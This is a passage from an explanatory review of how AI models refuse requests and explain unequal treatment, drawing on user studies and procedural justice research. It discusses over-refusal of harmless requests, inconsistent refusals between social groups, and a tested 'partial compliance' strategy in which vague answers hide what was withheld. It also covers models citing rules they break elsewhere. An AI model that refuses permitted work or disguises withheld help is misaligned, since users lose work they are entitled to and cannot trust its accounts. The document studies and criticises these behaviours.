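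In the third row, the assistant usually refuses even affectionate jokes about women, so the word "women" seems to trigger the refusal. If the assistant says it objects to stereotypes, the first column shows that this can't be the whole reason.

These patterns support an explanation without proving it. A model could produce the second row without anything inside it that resembles weighing harm, because the examples it learned from happened to be graded that way. The user could test the harm explanation further by changing the setting. It becomes more likely if the assistant refuses stereotyped jokes more often for a work dinner than for a hen party where the bride has approved them. A deliberate ban by the developer on jokes about women would also produce the third row, so the user would need to check the published rules.

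A user who tries many groups and reports only the biggest gap will overstate how differently the assistant treats them. If an assistant had a 20 percent chance of refusing any request, whatever the group, and the user tried ten groups 20 times each, the most and least refused groups would still differ by five or six refusals on average. *PowerBench* (2026), which compares refusals of the same kinds of request in different languages, corrects for this by shuffling the language labels to estimate the gap chance would produce, and counting only the excess. It also found that two models' rankings of the languages barely agreed, so a result for one assistant may not hold for another.

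### What an assistant can truthfully say in one conversation

Within a conversation, an assistant can't see how it answered other users, how often it refuses, or what was in its training data. It can see the two requests, its two answers and any instructions the developer has placed in front of it. It can therefore check whether the reason it gave applies to both requests, and it can judge them again. In the running example, it could truthfully say:

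> I wrote ten jokes about men but declined to write ten about women. I said that stereotypes are harmful, but that applies to jokes about men too, so it doesn't explain the difference. I can't tell what caused it. I see no good reason now to treat the two requests differently, so here are the jokes about women.

If the assistant still thinks the requests differ, it can defend the difference as its present judgment. Suppose the user has since mentioned that the jokes are for a work dinner with one woman manager:

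> I'd rather not write jokes about women being bad managers for that dinner, because she would be the obvious target. That's how I see the request now, but I can't be sure it's why I declined earlier.

An assistant should be equally careful when it blames its training. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), an experiment on chatbot apologies, uses a scripted chatbot that suggests nursing or teaching to a girl who likes problem solving. One version of its apology attributes the suggestion to biases in its training data. That is plausible, but a real chatbot couldn't confirm it for a particular answer, so it could say that training data "may have" played a part.

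An assistant can cite a rule only if it can read the rule or knows the developer has published it, and even then it can't be sure the rule caused the refusal. If its instructions warn against stereotypes of any group, it can say so and add that it should have been as careful with the jokes about men. Reasoning models may also be able to reread the reasoning they wrote before answering. That reasoning is better evidence than an explanation composed afterwards, though Arcuschin and colleagues' results suggest that it may leave out the influence the user is asking about.

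When a user demands a confession, the assistant can admit what it did without guessing at a motive:

> You're right that I treated your two requests differently. I can't tell from one pair of answers whether I usually do this, and I can't observe my own biases. Sending each request several times in new chats will give you better evidence than anything I say about myself.

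## How users react to refusals and to the reasons given for them

A truthful explanation can still annoy the person who gets it. Researchers have studied how people react to chatbot refusals by asking volunteers to rate sample refusals and by looking at what people did after real ones. Most of these studies deal with a refusal on its own, but the user in the joke example can also see, just above the refusal, ten jokes of the kind the assistant now declines to write.

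### Experiments on ways of refusing

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two early studies comparing four styles of refusal: brief, factual, opinionated, and one that diverted the user to something else. One covered things the model was unable to do, and the other things its policies ruled out. Participants found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked being diverted.

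In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots, one for each kind of risk (offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy), and asked each one two questions. The questions looked harmless, such as a request for "classic jokes that stood the test of time". The researchers asked participants to imagine a good motive for one question and a bad motive for the other. For the jokes, the good motive was compiling a coffee-table book, and the bad one was finding jokes that could offend particular groups.

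Each chatbot answered one of the two questions in full and held back on the other, using one of four strategies. This produced 3,840 rated answers, with 1,920 full answers and 480 from each strategy. The table ranks the response types from most to least liked.

| Response | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | A complete and specific answer |
| Partial compliance | A vague, general answer, with no sign that anything was missing |
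| Refusal with an explanation | "I cannot assist with that because", followed by a reason |
| Redirection | A refusal, with an offer of information on a safer topic |
| Direct refusal | "I can't answer that" |

Every kind of refusal lowered people's ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness and transparency, their satisfaction, and their willingness to use it again. Partial compliance, which meant giving a vague answer, lowered all of these less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explaining the refusal also helped, but less than partial compliance. Explained refusals did slightly better than redirection, mostly because people found them more transparent.

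The user's motive hardly mattered. Its effect size, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.023 for helpfulness and at most 0.001 for everything else. However, a further analysis found that people with a bad motive took a refusal worse than people with a good one. They also preferred full compliance, even though the chatbot was then helping with something harmful. This limits what any satisfaction rating can show, because people dislike refusals that are right as well as those that are wrong.

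The best predictor of the ratings was whether people felt that the answer matched their expectations about how much the chatbot should share. This result is weaker than it sounds because participants reported the match on the same questionnaire as their ratings, and someone who is pleased with an answer may simply say that it met expectations. The result may still apply to the joke example, since a user who has just received ten jokes about men has every reason to expect ten about women.

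The questions may have made direct refusals look worse than they usually would. Some participants saw a chatbot refuse to explain how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are, which would seem unreasonable however it was worded. A refusal to write demeaning jokes is easier to understand. The researchers also assigned participants motives to act out, and each exchange ended after one answer, so nobody could ask the chatbot why it had refused.

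### Partial compliance that hides what is missing

An honest assistant would practise partial compliance differently from the winning strategy in this experiment. Zheng and colleagues told the model that wrote the answers to make them "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and not to say that it was refusing part of the request. They describe the result as an illusion of compliance. One sample answer, apparently about making some chemical, mentions "several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions" without elaborating.

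Participants rated these answers as more transparent than a direct refusal, although only the direct refusal admitted what the chatbot was doing. They had no way to know that a fuller answer existed, but a user who gets ten sharp jokes about men and then ten weak ones about women can compare them, and may conclude that the assistant is now being evasive as well as unfair. Anthropic's constitution also rules out this approach for Claude.

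In an open version, the assistant would write gentler jokes about women and tell the user that it had left out the ones about women being stupid. Zheng's team didn't test anything quite like this. The closest thing they tested was redirection, in which the chatbot openly declines and then offers something else. People liked redirection less than the hidden version, which may be partly because the chatbot admits that something is missing. But redirection also changes the topic, which gentler jokes would not, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the admission.

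The researchers also tested how nine models behave by default and found that they rarely used partial compliance. One cause may be the reward models that developers use in training, which score sample answers so that the chatbot learns to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The six reward models in the study often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a mismatch with what users want. The low rankings would be reasonable, though, if the reward models were penalising vague answers presented as help.

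### Reasons for rare and frequent refusals

A user who tests an assistant on several social groups may get one refusal after another. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested whether giving reasons still helps after repeated refusals. Each of the 599 participants saw 18 factual questions with an AI system's answers, some true and some false. In four of the five participant groups, two or four of the answers were refusals. Two of these four groups saw only a statement that the AI was unable to answer. The other two also saw a short reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

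Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. These are the averages for refusals:

| Refusals among the 18 answers | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two gains was statistically significant, so frequency, or something that came with it, mattered. Repetition is one possible explanation, because people who got two refusals saw each of the two stock reasons once, while people who got four saw each twice. A reason may become less effective when it starts to look like a template, in which case a new reason each time might work better.

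Even the best figure in the table is poor. Participants were about two points more satisfied with definite answers than with refusals. They preferred even false answers to refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusing some questions also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

Two refusals in 18 is a high rate by one real-world measure. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social topics, and found refusal rates between 1.2 and 3.9 percent. Someone who asks for jokes about one group after another is likely to see a much higher rate. Dai and colleagues also found that refusal behavior changed without any announcement. In August 2025, for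 example, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to refuse text about Israel, so two users who make the same request a month apart may be subject to different policies.

Nahar and colleagues tested reasons about missing knowledge and left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Unlike "I found conflicting information", a reason such as "these jokes would demean women" implies criticism of the person who asked for them, so it could easily be less welcome, but the experiment didn't measure how much less.

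### What models write when they refuse

Most of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected from 16 models gave an ethics-based reason, so users mostly get criticism of their request. An ethics-based reason presents the judgment as the model's own and places the fault in the request, whereas a policy-based reason attributes the limit to the model's developer.

Models differ a great deal in how often they explain their refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethics-based reason in 92 percent of its refusals, while GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92 percent of its own. Two Llama models from 2024 also mostly refused without giving a reason. A user who moves from an old assistant to a new one will therefore hear more reasons and more disapproval.

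Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had dropped to between 0 and 4 percent. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, describes how the chatbots she studied apologised and then told users what was "important" and "not appropriate". Developers seem to have since removed the apologies and kept much of the moral instruction. Li's team found that OpenAI's models became more evaluative between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, although OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant not to moralise.

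Newer models often make up for this with practical help. Averaged over all 16 models, 55 percent of refusals included an offer to help with something else, and 39 percent supplied a safer alternative. In the joke example, the alternative might be ten jokes about office life. Those jokes are useful to someone who just wants to make people laugh, but they don't address a complaint about unequal treatment.

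None of the models hedged its refusals with anything like "I'm not sure I should write this". Hedging is different from admitting that people disagree about a rule, but both require the model to present its refusal as less than settled. A refusal that cites harm but admits this disagreement would therefore differ from what current models tend to write, and developers would probably have to train models to write it.

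Li's team chose plainly harmful prompts, including requests about violent crime and child abuse, where moral language is easier to defend. Models may use milder language when refusing jokes. The team's worry that moralising refusals shame or provoke people is plausible, but the researchers studied only what the models wrote and did not test this with users.

### How people vote on refusals

Indirect evidence on that worry comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these contests, each with a single request, in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest into five types. The program matched the hand labels 88 percent of the time.

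| Type of answer | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 31% | 39% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 41% | 51% |

Some refusals competed against other refusals, which made winning easier. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of the time and technical refusals 13 percent. Answers that gave an ethical warning but still did the task won 27 percent, so voters evidently mind a warning much less than a refusal.

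Pasch's "ethical refusals" include any refusal over safety, legality or appropriateness, whatever reason the model gave. One example is a bare refusal to answer a question about hacking: "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." The 8 percent therefore combines bare refusals with refusals that cite policy or ethics. It can't show which kind voters disliked, so the table isn't proof that people hate moral reasons.

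The comparison with technical refusals has a related problem, because the two kinds of refusal follow different requests. A model refuses on technical grounds when someone asks for today's gold price, for example, and on ethical grounds when someone asks for something dubious. Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for answer length, but not for the subject of the request, and people who ask for dubious things may be harder to please.

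Pasch used OpenAI's tool for detecting harmful content to check how objectionable the requests were. The tool flagged only 30 percent of the requests that were refused on ethical grounds. The other 70 percent included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11 percent of contests when the tool had flagged the request and 7 percent when it hadn't. The figure was 17 percent for requests flagged as hateful, but this is weak evidence that users are more accepting when an assistant declines to demean a group, because it comes from only 41 refusals, about seven of which won. The true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 31 percent.

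Ethical refusals also won more often when they were longer or stayed closer to the subject of the request. The gain was about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. Length did not reliably help technical refusals, which may need less justification. Pasch could not tell whether the longer refusals contained reasons, alternatives or padding. If length itself softens a refusal, users who ask a model to attack men would get a more acceptable refusal than users who ask about other genders, because of the earlier finding that models write longer refusals when the target is men.

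Chatbot Arena visitors do see a contrast, because they compare two models' responses to the same request, and the winning model has often done what the other declined to do. The user asking for jokes instead sees one model treat two requests differently, and only that suggests that the assistant is applying a double standard.

### Whether people keep writing after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured behaviour rather than the opinions recorded in votes and ratings, by checking whether people write again after a chatbot refuses their first request. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model answers, so a simple comparison of refused and answered requests overstates the effect of refusals. For Koala, an early open model, that comparison shows a drop of 21 percentage points in the share of people who write again. Kireyev's adjusted estimate is a drop of 3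 points, which is not clearly different from zero.

The adjustment relies on chance, which can make a model refuse a request from one person and grant the same request from another. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment:

1. Take logs of real conversations and keep those in which a moderation tool rates the first message as at least slightly risky.
2. Have a language model label each first answer as a refusal or not.
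3. Match conversations that began with nearly the same message but in which the model refused one person and answered the other.
4. Compare how often the people in each set wrote again.

If 50 of 100 people wrote again after an answer and 40 of 100 did so after a refusal, the refusal lowered the share who continued by 10 percentage points. In one real pair, two people sent the open model Vicuna the same request for a violent gangster's speech. It refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued. Few conversations match this closely, so Kireyev's main estimates also use the rest, with statistical models that predict from each message how likely a refusal was and how likely the person was to continue.

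Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 pairings of a model with a set of logs. Thirteen of the pairings had enough data for a precise estimate. Of those, seven showed a loss of 3 to 17 points, and six showed no clear effect.

| Model and logs | Change in people writing again after a refusal |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 points |
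| GPT-4o, general conversations | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o, mostly risky conversations | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.2 points (no clear effect) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly risky conversations | +8.2 points (no clear effect) |

In the two rows for GPT-4o, the same version lost more than twice as many people in ordinary conversations as in a collection weighted towards risky ones, so the losses depend on the users as well as the model. Perhaps people who send risky requests are used to refusals. The apparent decline in losses from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 mini could likewise reflect better refusals, different users or both. All of these models are now old, and none of the estimates covers an assistant in the style that Li's team found in 2026, which often gives moral reasons and hardly ever apologises.

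The GPT-3.5 row shows why writing again after a refusal is a poor sign that a user is content. Among users who replied to a refusal with text, 78 percent repeated or escalated the request. Others sent an empty message to make the model try again. The user in the joke example also writes again, to ask why the assistant won't do for women what it just did for men. Kireyev's measure would not count that conversation as lost to the refusal, even though the user is complaining.

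The method assumes that when messages have the same content, whether the model refuses depends only on chance. That is reasonable for exact duplicates but less so for near-duplicates, some of which seem to be one template with different identities filled in. If a model refuses a template about Muslims and answers it about Christians, the difference is due to the group, not chance. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn each result. In six of the 13 cases, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal. A weaker influence could overturn the other seven.

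Kireyev also split the refusals of one GPT-4 Turbo model by length. Short refusals lost 16.6 points and long ones lost 9.6. This was only a check that the overall result didn't depend on one style of refusal, but the difference is in the same direction as in the Chatbot Arena votes.

### The experiment that is missing

No one seems to have tested how people react when they see a chatbot handle the same request differently for two social groups, or how they judge the chatbot's reason for doing so. Such a study may exist outside the literature on refusals, but the closest studies all lack something essential.

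Zheng's experiment came closer than intended to testing how users react to inconsistency. Every participant saw each chatbot grant one request and hold back on another of the same general kind, such as requests for classic jokes and for examples of satire. But the two requests differed in topic, neither named a social group, and the questionnaire asked about each answer separately. Because the order was random, the existing data could still show whether a refusal annoys people more when it follows a full answer than when it comes first.

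In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), 85 mostly young and well-educated people rated the fairness of a system after seeing how accurate it was for two racial groups, such as 95 percent for one and 85 percent for the other. The study did not involve refusals, but a refusal experiment could use the same format. Some participants would see the assistant answer a request about one social group and refuse the same request about another, while others would see only the refusal. The difference between the two sets of ratings would be the effect of seeing the comparison.

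In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, telling participants that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups made them rate hiring decisions as slightly less procedurally fair. It didn't change how fair they thought the outcomes or the treatment of applicants were. A chatbot that gives a harm reason, such as discrimination against women, may not change users' opinions much either. But participants already considered hiring unfair on average, so their ratings had less room to fall.

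Some findings probably carry over to the joke example. Users are likely to react worst to a bare refusal, because it did badly in both experiments that compared styles of refusal and because it doesn't answer a user who has asked "why?" The unequal pair of responses should worsen the reaction, if expectations matter as much as Zheng's participants suggested. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) argues that people using AI for mental health support experience a refusal as part of a whole conversation, and in the joke example that conversation already contains the evidence for the user's complaint.

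The benefit of giving a reason is harder to apply to complaints about inconsistency, because each reason in these experiments explained a single refusal and participants had no other response to compare it with. "Stereotypes are harmful" would have counted as an explained refusal in Zheng's study, and it might have scored better than a refusal with no reason. But if the assistant says this after writing ten stereotyped jokes about men, it invokes a principle it has just ignored, which could do worse than giving no reason. A reason based on a real difference between the two requests avoids this problem, but we can only guess whether people would accept it.

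Satisfaction would also be the wrong measure for choosing among the five replies. People in these studies preferred to get what they asked for, even when they imagined a harmful purpose, so an assistant that corrects itself by writing the jokes about women would almost certainly score higher than one that defends its refusal, whichever was right. A developer that trained on such scores would teach its assistant to give in to anyone who complained. The scores also come only from the people making requests. If the assistant declined in order to spare the one woman manager at a company dinner, her view of the refusal matters too, and none of these studies measured the reactions of anyone in her position.

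## What procedural justice research shows about explaining unwelcome decisions

People can dislike a decision and still think it was fair. Psychologists have studied this for about fifty years, mostly in courts, workplaces and policing, where somebody has to lose the case or miss the promotion. Colquitt notes in *Organizational Justice*, a 2012 handbook chapter, that hundreds of studies have found that perceptions of fairness are distinct from satisfaction with the outcome. This matters for the joke example because a user who wanted ten jokes about women will be dissatisfied with almost any refusal, however fair it is.

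### Four kinds of fairness

The early research was about outcomes. In 1965 Adams proposed that people compare what they get for what they put in with what somebody else gets:

my outcome ÷ my input = the other person's outcome ÷ the other person's input

An employee who earns $800 for 40 hours and a colleague who earns $400 for 20 both get $20 an hour, so neither should feel cheated. Researchers now call the fairness of outcomes distributive justice, and they accept other standards for it too, such as equal shares or shares according to need.

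In 1975 Thibaut and Walker argued that people in a legal dispute judge the courtroom procedure as well as the verdict, and think the procedure fairer if they can put their case in the hope of influencing the result. Researchers usually call this opportunity "voice". In 1980 Leventhal listed further rules for a fair procedure, including consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy, correctability (a way to put mistakes right) and ethicality.

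Bies and Moag, who were studying recruitment, pointed out in 1986 that someone also has to tell people about a decision, and argued that this person should be respectful and justify the decision honestly. Greenberg later separated respect, which he called interpersonal justice, from honest and adequate reasons, which he called informational justice. The right-hand column below adapts the four kinds of justice to the joke example.

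| Kind of fairness | What people look for | A question for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | An outcome that fits an accepted standard | Did you get what you should have got? |
| Procedural | Voice, consistency, lack of bias, accuracy, a way to correct mistakes | Did the assistant apply the same standard to both requests? |
| Interpersonal | Respect and propriety | Was the assistant polite to you? |
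| Informational | Honest and adequate reasons | Did the assistant explain itself candidly? |

Colquitt tested this division in 2001 with a questionnaire that closely followed the earlier writers' criteria. In two separate samples, a model with four kinds of fairness fitted the answers better than models with one, two or three. But the kinds overlap. Procedural and informational justice typically correlate in the 0.60s, so they share 36 to 48 percent of their variance (the square of the correlation). A user who thinks the assistant applied a double standard will therefore tend to call its explanation dishonest too, and the questionnaire can't show which judgment came first.

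Folger and Konovsky asked employees at a manufacturing plant about their latest pay rise. The fairness of the procedure better predicted whether they trusted their supervisor, while the fairness of the amount better predicted whether they were happy with their pay. By analogy, an assistant's explanation may improve the user's trust in the assistant more than their feelings about the missing jokes.

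Tom Tyler applied these ideas to the law. In his theory, people who think the police and courts treat them fairly come to see those authorities as legitimate, and so feel they ought to obey. Researchers usually test this with surveys that ask how the police treat people and whether the respondent feels obliged to follow the law. Definitions of fair treatment vary, but Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, find three elements in all of them: respect, neutrality, and a chance for people to explain themselves. Nobody has a duty to obey a chatbot, so the nearest equivalent to feeling obliged to obey is accepting that the chatbot's developer may decide what it writes.

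### What the consistency rule requires

Leventhal's consistency rule is the part of this research closest to the user's complaint, and theorists aren't the only people who care about it. In 1986 Greenberg asked managers to recall a performance rating they had found especially fair or unfair and to name the main reason. Their answers included consistent standards, the chance to give input, and the chance to challenge the rating.

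The rule applies to the procedure, so outcomes can differ. A teacher who marks two essays by the same scheme can give one an A and the other a C. Likewise, an assistant is consistent if it asks whether the jokes in each request would present a group as inferior, even if the answers differ. It is inconsistent if it refuses a request because it contains the word "women" but doesn't react that way to any word about men. The user can't tell which happened from the outcomes alone, so an assistant that defends the difference has to name its test and give the result for each request.

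In the workplace studies, an employee who complains of inconsistency has usually been treated worse than someone else. In the joke example, the same user made both requests, and the assistant treated men and women differently as subjects of jokes. The user may resent that the assistant refused to joke about women, or that it mocked men. Writing the jokes about women would resolve the first complaint but not the second, for which the assistant should admit that some of its jokes about men were a mistake.

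### How much an explanation helps

Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, describe some of the first experiments. Bies and Shapiro gave business students accounts of a manager's questionable conduct. The half who also read an excuse for it thought the manager was fairer. Bies and Shapiro then asked students to remember a boss turning down their request. Those who rated the explanation as more adequate also rated the boss as fairer and felt less anger. The second study is closer to a chatbot refusing a request, but its evidence is weaker because people who like their boss may remember the explanation more kindly.

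Shaw, Wild and Colquitt combined 54 independent samples in *To justify or excuse?* (2003). They found that explanations strongly affected perceived fairness and whether people cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. The effects were larger when the outcome was unfavourable. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, employees were about 43 percent less likely to retaliate against an unpleasant decision if they got an adequate explanation. The 54 samples come from research published between 1986 and 2001, so they aren't direct evidence about explanations from machines.

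Bobocel and Zdaniuk report a consensus that an explanation works only if the listener judges it adequate, which depends on whether the reason seems sound and the speaker sincere. Greenberg's experiments found that thorough information and concern for the listener each helped, and that the combination helped most. But when Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave people bad news with a polite message or an apology that had no real content, these people thought their treatment was less fair and more manipulative than people who got only the bad news did.

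The sample bare refusal, which apologizes and then offers something else, has much the same form as those empty messages. Letters turning down customers are another fairly close parallel, since they are also short and written. In Ohio State University's *Up-Front Rejection The Best Policy For Most Refusal Letters* (1999), the English professor Kitty Locker says that readers were more likely to think a refusal was fair when it gave a brief reason. Locker also recommends putting the bad news first and suggesting an alternative where possible.

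Written explanations have a disadvantage, though. Shapiro and colleagues found that the qualities of a good explanation mattered more when someone gave it aloud, probably because tone and expression helped convey sincerity. A user reading a chat has only the words, and can scroll up to compare them with what the assistant did earlier.

### Justifications and excuses

Researchers who study explanations distinguish justifications from excuses. People who justify an act accept responsibility for it but deny that it was as bad as it looks, often by appealing to a higher value, while people who make an excuse admit that the result was bad but deny responsibility for it. A manager who refuses a pay rise might justify the refusal by saying that the money is going to lower-paid staff, or excuse it by saying that head office has frozen all salaries.

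An assistant that gives an ethics-based reason offers a justification, presenting the refusal as right because the jokes would do harm. A policy-based reason resembles an excuse, since "my guidelines don't allow it" moves responsibility to the developer. It isn't quite an excuse, because an assistant can cite its guidelines without conceding that the refusal was regrettable. It also excuses only the assistant. The developer wrote the guidelines, so citing them gives the user reason to ask the developer for a justification.

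In the studies that Shaw, Wild and Colquitt combined, excuses worked better than justifications. According to PLANSPONSOR, Shaw's explanation is that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A good excuse removes the alternative, because the manager could not have done anything else. With a justification, the manager still had an alternative, and the listener may not agree that the manager's goal was worth more.

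This suggests that "my guidelines don't allow it" should annoy people less than "that would be harmful". But an excuse works only if people believe the speaker had no choice, and here the user has just watched the assistant write ten jokes about men. A rule against jokes about either sex can't be why it refused to write jokes about women. The excuse would need a rule that treats women differently, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have published no such rule.

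An assistant should give an excuse only if it is true. A developer could be tempted by one that is believable but false, since users seldom look up the rules. In the Oversight Board's tests, models cited a policy against criticising world leaders but broke it for other leaders, which anyone could have discovered by running both requests. A false excuse also leads the user to blame the developer for a rule it never made. If the true cause may be a side effect of training, the assistant can offer that as a possibility, which is an honest but weak excuse.

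Excuses can do harm even when people accept them. Bobocel and colleagues asked people to imagine that their manager had denied them something. If the manager shifted responsibility to others, people found the manager friendlier but a weaker leader. An assistant that keeps pointing to its developer may also seem pleasant but powerless. Colquitt also describes three studies that measured the fairness of supervisors and of organisations separately. In all three, the supervisor's fairness better predicted how much employees voluntarily helped, even when the help was for the organisation. If users resemble employees in this, a developer's reputation may depend more on how its assistant handles a complaint than on the rules the developer publishes.

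The advantage of excuses may also disappear once someone has complained. Conlon and Murray studied companies' replies to letters of complaint and found that customers reacted better to replies that accepted responsibility, whether by apology or justification, than to excuses or evasion. An apology combined with a justification worked better than either alone. They reasoned that people who write to complain have already decided who is to blame, so an excuse contradicts them. The user in the joke example has already decided too. *Explanations*, another study of service failures, found that apologies and excuses satisfied customers more than justifications, but only when customers thought the explanation was good. Because these results conflict, the quality of an explanation seems a safer guide than its type.

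The evidence on apologizing when making a correction is encouraging but limited. Two studies cited by Bobocel and Zdaniuk found that apologies reduced perceived injustice less than justifications did. But Conlon and Murray's combination is easy to use in a chat. The assistant can admit that it treated the two requests differently and didn't say why, then give whatever true reason it has for what it will do now.

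### When people can compare outcomes

People often can't tell whether an outcome is fair. Someone who gets a $500 bonus, for example, can't judge it without knowing what colleagues got. *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know* (van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, 1997) found that people in this position judge by the procedure instead. If the boss listened to them and decided carefully, they infer that the $500 is probably fair. If they know that everyone else got $1,000, they can judge the bonus directly, and the boss's care affects their judgment much less.

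This limits how much an assistant can rely on the research on fair process. A user who asks only for jokes about women doesn't know how the assistant treats other groups, so courtesy and a sensible reason may be enough to make a refusal seem fair. But someone who has run both prompts and received ten jokes about men will judge the same refusal and reason against those jokes, as will anyone who sees a screenshot of both responses.

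The user is comparing two of their own results, while van den Bos and colleagues had in mind comparisons with other people's outcomes. That could make the comparison more persuasive, since nothing about the person asking has changed and the assistant can't say that someone else was more deserving. Folger's experiments also suggest this. People who could easily imagine a better outcome under a different procedure were angry unless they got a credible explanation, and the joke user has already seen a better outcome in one of their two results.

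*High procedural fairness*, a study by Brockner and colleagues, cites more than 40 others in which a fair process mattered more when the outcome was bad. A refusal is a bad outcome, so fair treatment should matter a good deal to this user. This is compatible with the previous finding, which concerns whether people know how their outcome compares rather than whether it is bad. Brockner's team also found that losers take a bad outcome more personally after a fair process, because they have nobody else to blame. An assistant that seems scrupulously fair and says the jokes would be harmful may therefore leave the user feeling accused.

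If the user can compare outcomes, an explanation has to address the comparison. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) argues that people affected by an AI system's decision value an explanation as evidence of whether the decision was fair. An explanation can provide this evidence by showing that something within the person's control, such as asking for gentler jokes, would have changed the result, or that changing an irrelevant fact about a group would not have. The user who asked for jokes has already changed "men" to "women" and got a different result. The assistant therefore has to argue that the group was relevant or concede that it made a mistake.

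### When people have a moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude that someone holds as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference. Linda Skitka argues that these convictions are part of people's sense of who they are, so people defend them against decisions that threaten them. Skitka (2002) examined people's views on abortion, civil rights and immigration. When political institutions posed no obvious threat to those views, holding them as moral convictions made no difference to how fair people thought the institutions were. Under threat, in Skitka's account, people judge a decision by whether it gives the right answer, and a fair process no longer persuades them to accept it.

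In one study in Skitka (2001), people thought it unfair to convict a defendant they believed innocent or to acquit one they believed guilty, whether or not the investigation and trial had been fair. In the other, people thought a guilty defendant's death was equally fair whether it followed a trial or vigilantes killed the defendant. The procedure mattered only when the defendant's guilt was unclear.

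In 2008, Napier and Tyler questioned whether moral convictions really override the influence of a fair process. Skitka and Mullen (2008), in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, replied that they do. They also defended their method of analysis, which relied on what people thought of the procedure before they knew the decision. Someone who hates a verdict may afterwards call the trial unfair for that reason, which would make procedure and acceptance look connected even if the trial made nobody more willing to accept the verdict. Among people with strong convictions, earlier views of the procedure had little or no effect on whether they later thought the outcome fair or accepted it.

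They did concede that people's views of the procedure beforehand sometimes predicted their views of it afterwards, even when those people had a moral stake in the result. A court known to be fair may therefore keep that reputation with people who reject its verdict. Skitka and Mullen have the stronger argument about whether those people accept the verdict, although the "often" in their title leaves room for exceptions.

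Whether this limit applies to the joke user depends on why the user is complaining. A decent explanation might satisfy someone who wants material for a party, which is only a preference. The belief that treating the sexes differently is always wrong is a conviction, and so is the belief that nobody should mock women while women still face discrimination. Skitka (2021) describes such attitudes as comparatively immune to authority and to the opinions of peers, so telling someone who holds either belief what the developer's rules say is unlikely to help. Their anger can also spread to other behavior. In two experiments reported in *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) found that outcomes that violate people's moral standards make those people behave worse themselves.

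An assistant shouldn't aim for acceptance from users like these. It can still describe accurately what it did and avoid telling them that their principle is a misunderstanding. Giving harm as the reason while acknowledging the dispute has an advantage here, because someone who favours formal equality can find the answer honest without giving up that view.

### Whether fair treatment causes legitimacy

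Most of the evidence for Tyler's theory is correlational. People who think the police treat citizens fairly also tend to think the police are legitimate, but people who already trust the police may see the same traffic stop as more courteous than others do. In 2017 Nagin and Telep challenged the widely held view that research had shown that fair treatment makes people more willing to obey the law. According to *Recent publications on procedural fairness* (2017), they thought it was too early to base police reform on the theory without better causal studies, while Tyler argued that experiments and other causal research from different fields were enough to go ahead. Nagin and Telep reviewed newer evidence in 2020 and reached a similar conclusion about the effect on crime.

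*Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined whether fair policing or police legitimacy came first, and whether stable differences between people might explain both. It concluded that, at least for young offenders, it remains unclear whether fair policing makes the police seem more legitimate.

The best field trial also gives the theory only partial support. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly split 28 officers in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston into two equal groups. One group had 40 hours of training in giving people a voice, being neutral, showing respect and demonstrating good motives. The other had half a day on tactics. They also randomly assigned 120 high-crime streets to the two groups. Observers who didn't know which officers had the longer training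 rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions.

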